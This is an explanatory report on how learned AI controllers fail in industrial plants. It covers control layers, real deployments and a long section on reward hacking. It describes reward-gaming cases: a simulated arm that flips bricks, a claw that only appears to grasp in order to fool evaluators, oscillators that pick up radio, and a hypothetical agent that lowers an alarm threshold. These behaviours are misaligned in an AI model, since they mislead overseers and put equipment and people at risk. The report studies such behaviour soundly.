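# How AI fails when it controls industrial machinery

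## What does it mean for an AI model to control a machine?

Industrial control means keeping a physical process, such as the flow in a pipe or the movement of a robot arm, close to a desired state. For decades, computers have done most of this work by following rules that engineers wrote. In some plants, an AI model now does part of it. For example, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2023) announced that the chemical manufacturer ENEOS Materials would adopt one of Yokogawa's AI algorithms, which had controlled a distillation column for almost a year in a field test.

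An AI model controls a machine when its outputs change what the machine does. Such a model is a learned controller, whether it was trained on data or by trial and error. It can work exactly as built and still cause damage, either because it pursues the wrong objective or because the plant's conditions no longer match those it was trained in. Both failures are easier to follow after looking at an ordinary control system, such as one for a tank of water.

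### A tank and its control loop

Suppose a tank three metres high supplies water to a small factory. Water enters through a valve and leaves whenever the factory draws it. The owners want the level to stay near two metres, high enough to feed the pumps and well below the brim. A sensor measures the level. A controller compares the reading with the two-metre target, called the setpoint, and works out how far to open the valve. A motor, the actuator, turns the valve. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. In its 2023 guide to securing operational technology (computers that sense or move physical things), the US standards agency NIST describes control loops in general as having these same parts: sensors, a controller, actuators and the process under control.

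The physics of the tank fits on one line:

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

If a tank's floor measures two square metres and the valve lets in ten litres a second more than the factory draws, the level rises five millimetres a second, or 30 centimetres a minute. The simplest useful controller opens the valve in proportion to how far the level is below its target. Most real controllers also allow for how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. Engineers call these proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, and they dominate this kind of work, according to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025).

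### The layers around the loop

A large plant has many such loops, and something has to choose their setpoints. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual arrangement in chemical manufacturing. At the bottom, a regulatory layer of fast feedback loops acts on the equipment within seconds. The supervisory layer above it is often a model predictive controller, a program that uses a model of the plant to predict the results of different plans, applies the first step of the best one, and then plans again. Above that, an economic calculation revises the production targets every few hours or days. For the tank, this upper level might raise the setpoint to 2.5 metres at midnight, when electricity for pumping is cheap, and the fast loop would then bring the tank to that level.

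The layers need to run at different speeds, because if the supervisor moves the setpoint before the loop below has settled, the two start to work against each other. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) calls for lower loops that respond at least five times faster than the ones above them. A learned controller could therefore upset a plant by revising its setpoints too often, even if each one was sensible.

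Operators come next. They watch the process on screens, from which they can change setpoints, and alarms alert them when a value leaves its normal range. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in a hundred.

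The last layer, the safety instrumented system, is separate from the main controller. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. A safe state is one in which the machine can remain without causing harm, which is not always "off". On the tank, this system could be a float switch at 2.8 metres that shuts a second valve, whatever the main controller is doing. HSE calls this kind of device a trip. An interlock works earlier, by blocking a command that might start a hazard, such as opening the inlet while someone is cleaning the tank.

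NIST explains that engineers often keep the safety system independent of the ordinary control system so that a control failure cannot disable it, though some modern designs let the two communicate. If the float switch and the main controller shared one level sensor, a stuck reading would cause both to fail.

### Where learned controllers enter

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The state is the condition of the process at one moment. For the tank, it is the water level and the rate at which the factory is drawing water. An action is what the controller does, here setting the valve position. The reward is a number that scores each step, perhaps zero when the level is exactly two metres and more negative the further the level is from that. The policy is the rule that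 turns what the controller observes into an action, such as "below 1.9 metres, open the valve to 60 per cent". In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, which doesn't contain a rule that people can read.

Bloor and colleagues write of minimising costs, as control engineers tend to, which is the same as maximising rewards with the sign reversed. The aim is to optimise the total over time, so a policy may do worse for a minute if that improves the result over the hour. The same action doesn't always have the same result. In their example of a chemical process, turning up the coolant lowers the temperature with 90 per cent probability and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

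An RL policy can move the tank's valve itself, or it can choose the setpoint and leave the valve to an ordinary control loop. Other designs are a compromise between the two. Bloor and colleagues describe some work that uses RL to tune a PID controller and other work that builds the PID structure into the policy's neural network. At ENEOS Materials, the AI gained control in steps. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators at first entered the AI's proposed values into the control system by hand, and the AI later operated two valves directly.

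Other controllers are optimisers, which search for an action each time they need one. They work like the model predictive controller described above, except that their model of the plant comes from data instead of physical equations. For example, an optimiser could predict tomorrow's water level under many possible valve schedules and pick the schedule with the best forecast. The accuracy of its predictions limits how good its plan can be. An RL policy can choose an action immediately because it does its searching during training. Optimisers belong mainly in the supervisory layer, although *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* identifies uses for machine learning at every level of the stack.

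Some robots now use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on web images and text, then train it further on robot data, according to Kadam and Parsa's survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). These models are slow for motor control. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) gives the example of π0, a well-known model that runs twice a second. Each run outputs a batch of 10 to 50 future actions, which the robot carries out in order before the next batch. The robot arms in a Siemens factory trial need 500 commands a second, so faster software supplies the commands in between (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, 2026). The model's role is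 therefore something like a supervisor's, above the robot's own control loops.

Language-model agents control machines by calling software functions. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model receives information about its surroundings, selects a tool, and repeats until it reaches the goal. In a factory, the tools can be machine functions that a standard called OPC UA makes available over the network. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) presents a design in which a worker can type "Set temperature to 80 °C". The language model picks the right function and fills in the number, and conventional code writes the value to the machine. An agent in charge of the tank might respond to the instruction "fill up before the night shift" by writing 2.5 to the setpoint. Which layer such an agent reaches depends on which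 functions the engineers have exposed to it, and these can include functions that change alarm limits.

Any of these models may either advise an operator or act directly. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, urge more caution when a model acts. In joint guidance with seven partner agencies, they also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, which would keep them out of the layer with the float switch.

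### Wrong objectives and unfamiliar conditions

The tank's owners want it to always supply the factory and never overflow. The computer needs a goal it can measure, so they program it to minimise the gap between the sensor reading and two metres. That gap is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a controller is trained or told to improve in place of what its owners want. Keeping the gap small usually also keeps the factory supplied and prevents overflow.

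Specification gaming occurs when a controller satisfies its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. For example, a language-model agent told to clear the low-level alarm could lower the alarm threshold instead of adding water. Reward hacking is specification gaming that arises from optimising a policy against a reward. If the inlet pipe ends so close to the sensor that a short burst of water splashes it and raises the reading, an RL policy might learn that well-timed bursts earn as much reward as a full tank.

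*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some researchers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during RL training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring rule. An action meets the paper's own test for gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. A controller that floods the floor and scores badly has failed, but its failure is not gaming under this test.

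The flaw can lie in the training environment as well as in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems and separates those in which the system gamed its training signal from those in which it broke the intended limits of its training environment. Its example of a badly chosen objective is a cleaning robot that minimises visible clutter by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. A hypothetical example of the second type is a policy trained in a tank simulator whose programmers forgot that valves take time to move. The policy could come to rely on a valve that opens instantly, which no real valve does.

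Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller learned in and those it works in, and it can cause failures even when the objective has no flaw. Suppose the policy was trained during a summer of steady demand, and in autumn the factory opens another production line. The valve positions that held the level in July now let it fall. CISA and ASD's ACSC list model drift, a gradual form of this shift, among the known risks of AI in industrial plants, and note that changes to a production process can degrade a model. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that even small changes to a scene cause some vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores to fail.

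The two problems can look identical from the factory floor, since either may leave the tank empty. The recorded reward is a rough way to tell them apart. If the reward stayed high while the tank ran dry, the objective or its measurement was at fault. If the reward fell along with the water level, the cause is more likely to be unfamiliar conditions or poor training.

### Broken parts, bugs and attacks

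When a tank overflows, an investigator has to rule out causes that predate AI. A valve may have jammed, or a programmer may have typed "greater than" instead of "less than", in which case the code doesn't do what its author meant and someone can find the faulty line. An intruder may also have changed the setpoint. NIST counts unauthorised changes to commands and alarm thresholds among the incidents plants should expect. In a pure case of reward hacking or distribution shift, however, every part works, the software runs as written and nobody has interfered.

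HSE separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, which come from the way people specified, designed or maintained a system. A spare valve helps against random failure because two valves seldom jam at the same moment. Adding an identical copy of a bad policy doesn't help, because the copy would make the same mistake when given the same readings. To guard against systematic failures, HSE recommends a carefully managed design process and diversity, meaning protection that works on a different principle.

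A failure can have more than one cause. A stuck sensor is a broken part, but if the training data never included one, the policy also faces conditions it wasn't trained for. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by feeding the controller false readings.

### What differs from chat

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person usually reads it before anything happens. A learned controller's output goes straight to a valve or a motor. With the inflow ten litres a second too high, the tank goes from two metres to the brim in 200 seconds, which is not long for an operator with other screens to watch. CISA and ASD’s ACSC warn of exactly this with AI that directly influences control: problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. (A chatbot that can send email or run code has already lost some of this protection, so the difference is partly one of degree.)

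The controller also relies entirely on its sensors for information about its surroundings. In the Siemens trial, a robot had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and place it in a cardboard box. Zhu and colleagues traced a large share of the failures to poor camera views of the objects. In 23 per cent of the failed attempts, the robot took more than one bag because the model could not detect where one ended and the next began. A person would have leaned over for a better look, but the robot had only the views its engineers had given it.

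Errors also carry over, because each action changes the state from which the model makes its next decision. In the same trial, a grasp from a poor angle could lead to a failed insertion several movements later. Training only on good demonstrations gives a model few examples of the situations its own mistakes create, so the Siemens team recorded 242 extra demonstrations of recovery from errors such as failed grasps. Kadam and Parsa note that planning actions in batches reduces this build-up of error, but in the basic version of the method the robot then moves for a while without new observations.

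Some effects are permanent. A user can delete a bad chat reply and ask again, and water on a concrete floor is almost as easy to fix, but water in the factory's electrical cabinets may destroy them. For a plant, an action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier condition within an acceptable time and cost. NIST warns that rebooting a component, the standard fix for a misbehaving office computer, is usually unacceptable in industrial systems because many of the processes they run cannot stop and start without disrupting production.

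## How do learned controllers run real plants today?

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public account of a learned controller running real equipment. It describes trials in which DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane put an RL system in charge of cooling at a university campus and at a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It reports the system's faults at length as well as its savings.

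### The cooling plants

In a large building, cold water circulates and absorbs heat from the air. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, move that heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outdoors release it by evaporation. The chillers use less power when the towers supply colder water, but the towers use more power to produce it. The water temperature that minimizes their combined power use changes with the weather and with how much cooling the building needs.

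Normally a rule-based program controls which machines run and gives each one its setpoints. In the trials, the RL controller took over this supervisory job, while the equipment's own control loops still worked to reach each setpoint. Every five minutes, the controller received 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flows and which machines were on, which engineers had chosen from 176 available. It then output 12 numbers, including a water temperature for each chiller (between 40 and 52 °F, or about 4 and 11 °C), the flow of water to the towers, and how many towers and pumps to run.

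The reward at each step was the negative of the plant's energy use. Comfort and safety requirements were separate constraints, 59 on the controller's actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Software can enforce a limit on an action, such as a minimum setpoint, before the action takes effect. But whether a reading stays within its limit, such as supply water at or below 45 °F, depends on how the plant responds, so the controller had to forecast the reading.

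### How the controller chose an action

The forecasts came from ten neural networks with the same design, each with a different random start. Given the current measurements and a possible action, each network predicted 25 quantities: the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes, and the most extreme value that each of the 24 limited readings would reach in that time. Each decision then took four steps:

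1. Generate up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy all the action constraints. Most are close to the current settings and a few are further away.
2. Run every candidate through the ten networks.
3. Discard the candidates that the networks predict will push a reading past its limit.
4. From the rest, pick the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

The controller used disagreement between the networks as a measure of its own uncertainty. For an upper limit, a candidate survived step 3 only if

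average forecast + spread of the forecasts ≤ limit

where the spread is the standard deviation across the ten networks. Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the average forecast is 44.5. With a spread of 0.3 the candidate passes, at 44.8. With a spread of 0.8 it fails, at 45.3. Step 4 added the spread to the energy forecast in the same way, which favoured actions whose effects the networks agreed on. In about one step in twenty, the controller instead tried a promising action that the networks were less sure about, provided it had passed the limit check. These experiments supplied data that cautious choices would never have produced, and the networks retrained every day on everything collected so far.

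This design resembles the optimisers in the previous section, but Luo and colleagues call it RL because each day's retraining evaluates the current policy on its own results, and the next day's choices build on that evaluation. They avoided a network that outputs actions directly because training one to satisfy so many constraints would have been hard.

Engineers kept some decisions out of the search. To protect the chillers, they could not be switched on and off more than once every two hours, but the forecasts reached only 15 minutes ahead, so engineers wrote the rules for how many chillers to run themselves. They also did not let the controller choose the order in which chillers take turns, because the effects of that choice unfold over weeks.

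### What the trials measured

The RL controller and the rule-based program ran on alternate days for three months at each site, so that a spell of mild weather wouldn't make one look more efficient than the other. The analysis left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The RL controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) matches the 9 per cent to the campus and the 13 per cent to the mixed-use complex, based on the order in which the original paper introduces the sites. The RL controller kept sensor readings within their limits about as reliably as the rule-based program did.

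The comparison was fairly demanding because engineers had tuned the rule-based program while preparing the sites. An untuned plant might have gained more. But the savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run close to capacity and leave little to optimise, and neither trial lasted a full year. Every author worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, so these are also company figures, but the published method gives outsiders a basis for judging them.

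### What went wrong

Early versions of the networks ignored their action inputs. Most of the available data came from the rule-based program, which had kept many settings the same throughout, so a network could predict energy use quite accurately from the weather and the load alone. But it was useless for control, because it gave the same forecast for all 100,000 candidate actions. The check on limits would also have been unreliable, because it relied on the networks' forecasts of the sensor readings.

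The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the networks' output with what engineers knew about the plant. For example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one at a low load of around 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons. Such changes had no effect on the early networks' output. Cutting the inputs down to the relevant ones helped, although it sometimes made the average error worse. Some networks' output still did not reflect the effect of a set of pumps that use a lot of power. The team then discarded the rule-based program's data and trained only on data from days when the RL controller ran the plant, even though there was about a tenth as much of it. From then on, the team relied mainly on the tests of cause and effect to decide whether to deploy a new model.

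Another fault was that, at some steps, every candidate action broke at least one constraint. Facility managers had picked some of the constraint values, and the constraints interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. When no candidate was allowed, the controller returned control to the rule-based program while engineers worked out which constraints conflicted. Other constraints were too tight. When the team compared the two controllers' decisions, it found the rule-based program taking actions that the RL controller would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them.

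The limits were difficult to write down. One capped a temperature using a nested formula with six other quantities, some of which changed over time. Managers could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance, and nobody had asked them to before. Even a list of 83 constraints could therefore be incomplete, and a controller scored only on energy is not penalized for entering a bad condition that the list leaves out.

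Temperature sensors also caused trouble, because they drift slowly and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. Data from before the jump then no longer match how the plant appears to behave. Cleaning a heat exchanger makes older data less representative too, because it immediately improves the chiller's efficiency. Daily retraining helps the controller adapt to such changes (a form of distribution shift), but this takes time because only about 300 new data points arrive each day.

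In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, where the 45 °F limit applied. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still get 45 °F at the main sensor. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements it discovered. It saved energy, but it also made the controller dependent on the calibration error. If a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor to match the main one, the same setpoint would have produced water at 47 °F, two degrees over the limit, until the controller adjusted.

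People could take back control of the plant at any time. The controller's choices had no effect until an operator turned on a switch, and either Trane or the DeepMind and Google team could disable it if its decisions made them uneasy. It was also removed from control automatically if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. The building's management system checked each action and could change an unsafe one. The team could not measure how much each fix contributed in the trials because it did not have time to test two versions side by side.

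### Google's data centres

The Trane trials built on work in Google's own data centres. The first version of the AI system, introduced in 2016, recommended cooling settings that human operators checked and applied. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators learned useful practices from it, such as spreading the load over more equipment. But the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could work without the manual step. By August 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, under the operators' supervision.

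Google's system ran on the same five-minute cycle as the later trials, using readings from thousands of sensors. The software ran in the cloud and checked each action against limits that operators had defined. The data centre's control system then checked the action against its own limits. Operators could return to the conventional rules at any time. Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

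According to Gamble and Gao, the savings grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. Only the company has reported these figures. They are also harder to interpret than those from the Trane trials, which compared the AI with a rival controller on alternate days. The baseline here is the data centres' performance before AI control, so changes in equipment or operating practice could explain part of the gain. The account ends in 2018, so it doesn't show what controls Google's cooling today.

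Sources disagree on whether this system counts as reinforcement learning (RL). Gamble and Gao describe a system that uses networks to predict energy use and searches for the best action, but they never use the term. Rawat will not count it unless a public primary source shows that it was an RL controller and not a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their own RL algorithm as similar to Google's. RL and predictive control are hard to tell apart when a system learns to forecast results and then searches through its forecasts. The label matters little for safety, because either way the controller optimises a measured quantity and relies on forecasts learned from past data.

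### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

Yokogawa's controller at ENEOS Materials acts one layer lower, directly on the valves. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by distillation. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators used to adjust two valves on one column about every 15 minutes. They had to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and conventional controllers had failed to do both. ENEOS chose this job for the AI because people were still doing it by hand, and did not change the control loops that already worked well.

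The cooling controller had to learn from live plants because its engineers had no accurate simulator, whereas the ENEOS controller trained in one. Engineers then compared its behaviour with past and live plant data and, according to Yokogawa (2022), checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Operators entered its recommendations by hand for six months. It took direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without an operator taking over or a batch missing its specification.

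Yokogawa reports that over the full field test of almost a year, the controller coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and that the same model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said the controller, by then in routine use, had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

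Every figure in this case comes from the vendor or its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The best-known figure, a 40 per cent cut in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions, compares the AI with manual control and covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's consumption. The four years in service are still meaningful evidence, because a controller that regularly upset the column would have been hard to keep running that long. The accounts lack the detail that Luo and colleagues provide, such as the reward formula and a list of faults, so a reader cannot tell whether the project avoided the problems of the cooling trials or solved them without reporting them.

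The AI sets valve positions only within rule-based limits. The alarms and interlocks the plant had before the AI remain active, and operators can switch the AI off.

### What is running in late 2026

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its RL agents were also working at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. They directly control the treatment unit's core process, the removal of acid gases from natural gas. The project reached direct control in three phases, after the agents were trained in a simulator. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), which reproduces the company's text, reports savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and in amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent in electricity. These are initial vendor results from an evaluation that was still under way.

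Rawat's survey of reinforcement learning in commercial use finds that companies commonly give the learned component one narrow job and keep the established control system around it. The cooling and chemical plants fit this pattern. Warehouses are harder to assess because company announcements and technical papers do not always describe the same system.

The largest example is Amazon, which has deployed a million robots across more than 300 facilities. It introduced DeepFleet as an AI model that would coordinate their movements and improve travel times by 10 per cent. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says DeepFleet already coordinates thousands of robots. The 10 per cent figure comes only from the company, and neither Amazon nor AWS gives a baseline for it. Amazon's technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), describes a more modest system, in which a set of models forecasts where robots will go while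 a central coordinator issues the tasks. Amazon's researchers tested the models on recorded data from seven warehouse floors, predicting 60 seconds ahead. The most accurate model overall misjudged the share of time that robots lose to congestion by 3.4 per cent, while one that treated the floor as an image was wrong by 187 per cent. In August 2025, the team was still developing uses for the models in Amazon's warehouses. It is therefore unclear how much control DeepFleet has over live robot traffic today.

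Individual robots have limited freedom so far. Amazon's Proteus, which moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms, works only in the dock areas of 25 US sites, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). In the first half of 2027, Amazon plans to introduce a new version in Europe that will take conversational instructions, work across the whole warehouse floor and decide its own priorities, routes and timing. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented two other systems. Blue Jay coordinated several robotic arms, but Amazon had stopped using it by February 2026. Project Eluna is an AI agent that helps human operators make decisions.

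A learned policy in logistics can have much wider reach when it controls stock instead of robots. Rawat reports that by October 2025 a single RL policy decided the restocking of all products on Tmall, Alibaba's shopping platform, covering more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses. The policy sets a target stock level for each product and orders enough to reach it, counting goods already on the way. It doesn't move machinery, but its orders determine how much the warehouses handle. Rawat treats the results as industry-reported and not independently audited.

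Public information about robots that handle objects comes mostly from trials, such as the Siemens one in packaging, and from company descriptions. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, uses machine learning to decide how to grasp and place items. AWS says that Vulcan's models retrain continuously, so its software can keep changing after engineers have tested it.

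## How can a controller score well while failing at its task?

Learned controllers improve whatever number their engineers score them on. In the Trane trials, that number was the cooling plant's energy use, which is close to what a building's owner pays for. If the number leaves out part of the owner's bill, a controller can improve the number while the bill goes up.

### A constructed example: fans without a meter

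The building and figures in this example are invented. The building's chillers cool water, and fans blow air over pipes of that water to cool the rooms. The chillers use less power when the water is warmer, but warmer water takes less heat out of the air, so the fans have to move more air. The owner wants to use as little electricity as possible overall. Only the chillers have a meter, so the engineers reward the controller only for low chiller power. The controller can choose among three water temperatures.

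| Water temperature | Chillers (metered) | Fans (unmetered) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 300 kW | 100 kW | 400 kW |
| 7 °C | 285 kW | 105 kW | 390 kW |
| 9 °C | 260 kW | 155 kW | 415 kW |

The controller settles on 9 °C, which gives the lowest chiller power. Compared with 6 °C, this saves 40 kW at the chillers but adds 55 kW at the fans, so the building uses 15 kW more. The chiller meter shows a saving of 13 per cent, and the controller's records don't show the overall increase because nobody logs the fans' power use.

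One fix is to measure the fans' power too and reward low total power. The best score then goes to 7 °C, which is also the best setting for the owner. But the reward still omits any effect that doesn't show up in the measured power. Tenants in warm corner offices might plug in desk fans and pay for the electricity themselves. Warmer water also removes less moisture from the air, and humidity isn't measured in units of power. To include it in the reward, someone would have to decide how many kilowatts a drier office is worth.

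The engineers could instead keep the old reward and forbid water above 7 °C, which needs no new meter. The controller would then pick 7 °C, again the best setting. This limits the damage from the wrong objective but doesn't correct it, and it works only because lower chiller power happens to go with lower total power between 6 and 7 °C. On a hot day, the fans might need 120 kW at 7 °C instead of 105. The total would then be 405 kW, 5 kW more than at 6 °C, but the controller would still choose 7 °C. On a mild day, the fans might barely need to speed up at 9 °C, and the limit would rule out a real saving.

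### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They compare two rewards, the proxy and the true reward, which measures what the owner really wants. The value of a policy under either reward is the total it can expect to collect over time. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

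proxy value of B > proxy value of A, and

true value of B < true value of A.

This means a controller could switch from A to B and raise its score while doing worse at its task. The policies "always 6 °C" and "always 9 °C" are such a pair. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never lower the true value.

Two rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons if one gives every policy the same value, leaving nothing to optimise, or if both rank all policies in the same order, making the proxy as good as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other unhackable pairs exist if a controller may use any policy, including those that choose actions partly at random. The result still holds if one considers only policies that score close to the best possible, or only those that are almost free of randomness.

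Their example of a cleaning robot helps show why randomness matters. Its owner cares equally about an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, but the reward gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot makes a firm yes-or-no choice about each room, this proxy is unhackable, because any policy that scores higher cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, which at least offsets the loss from skipping the kitchen.

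If the robot can choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, so it is worth 1 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen, which the proxy doesn't reward, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The second policy is worth 1.9 to the owner but only 0.9 under the proxy, so the proxy ranks it lower. This can happen because randomness allows two policies to differ very slightly on the rooms the proxy rewards, and even a slight difference is enough to reverse the order.

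For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. A controller that picks from a short list of fixed settings has a finite set of policies. But the proof doesn't show that the proxy an engineer has already chosen is unhackable. If the cleaning robot earns points only for cleaning the attic, the proxy is hackable even when the robot makes firm choices, because cleaning the attic then outscores cleaning both of the other rooms.

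Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is also strict. A proxy is hackable whether the policy it wrongly ranks higher uses one extra watt or doubles the electricity bill. The definition also does not depend on whether training would ever find that policy. "Hackable" therefore means that a failure is possible, and experiments are needed to measure how likely it is. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking in practice requires limiting which policies the system can use or how hard it optimises.

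### A brick, a claw and a radio

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The team therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, the reward was 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least three centimetres above the table and 1 for stacking it.

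Earlier versions went wrong in several ways. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that one version based the reward on the height of the brick's underside. When a brick lies upside down, its underside is on top, so the policy flipped the brick over and collected the reward without lifting it. In another version, the arm did not stack the brick because trying to stack it would have ended the lifting reward before the stacking reward began.

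Popov and colleagues corrected these faults, and the final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The arm was simulated, so the mistakes wasted only computing time. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller description of "stacked" would have to require that the brick's top be above its underside and that its underside line up with the top of the other brick. Such conditions are easy to leave out because no person would think to mention them.

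A natural remedy is to let people judge the result instead of writing a formula. In work by Paul Christiano and others, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better clip in each. The system worked out a reward function that fitted these choices, trained a policy on it and asked for more judgments as the policy improved. This worked well for a simulated backflip, which took about 900 judgments and less than an hour of a person's time.

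In a grasping task, a simulated robot moved its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The human evaluators saw the scene from a single angle and could not judge depth. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene. The robot was scored on a person's approval of a flat image, which failed as a measure of grasping for the same reason a badly placed sensor would.

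Both arms existed only in software. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a case in physical hardware. The experiment used evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning. A computer repeatedly rewired ten transistors through a board of electronic switches, measured the output and bred new designs from the best circuits. The goal was a circuit that generates a steady wave at 25,000 cycles a second, called an oscillator. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set an oscillator's timing, but this board had none.

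The score combined how strong the output was, how close it came to the target frequency and how constant the frequency stayed. Layzell had first tried rewarding only true oscillation, but it almost never arose by chance, so he gave credit for any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits also scored well, but a separate check with an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency jumped around. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Each measurement lasted only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals stayed steady for that long. A longer measurement might have exposed the problem.

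The starting credit for noise had the same purpose as the lifting reward for the brick. In both experiments, success at the real goal was too rare to learn from, so the designers rewarded something easier, and the search found a way to earn that reward without achieving the goal. Engineers face the same pressure to reward something easier in industrial tasks with rare or delayed results, such as avoiding a breakdown next year.

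### When a better optimiser gives a worse result

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable policies exploit a flawed reward more. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: managing road traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, then scored the policies on the true objective.

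In one traffic task, a policy controls the acceleration of cars joining a highway from a ramp, while simulated human drivers control the rest. The true objective includes a short average commute. The proxy replaces this with a high average speed, which sounds equivalent. Small networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the highway. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The highway cars far outnumbered the stopped ones, so the average speed rose, but the average commute got much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

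For five of the nine proxies, optimising the proxy reduced the true reward. In four of those cases, the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour beyond a certain size, and its proxy score jumped as its true score suddenly dropped. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Engineers can therefore test a small policy, see good results on both measures and get no warning about the larger policy they install next.

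The precision of the policy's control mattered as well as its network size. In a traffic task, giving the policy finer control over acceleration left its proxy score about the same but lowered its true score. A plant therefore has reason to repeat its tests when it replaces a coarse valve with a precise one or retrains its controller with a larger network, even if the reward hasn't changed.

Choosing a proxy that closely tracks the true objective in past data may not prevent such failures. Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most of their tasks, but reward hacking still occurred. The invented building could have the same problem. Over a normal year, chiller power and total power would rise and fall together with the weather, so a manager could reasonably use one as a guide to the other. The correlation breaks down when a controller looks for settings that lower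 only one of them.

The results depend partly on what the researchers counted as the true objective. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" objective was the cost of treatment, though many patients would prefer the proxy. Three of the five failures came from traffic, where the choice of objective is less controversial. Optimising the other four proxies did not cause this kind of failure. The study is good evidence that sudden failures can happen, but it doesn't show how often a plant manager should expect them.

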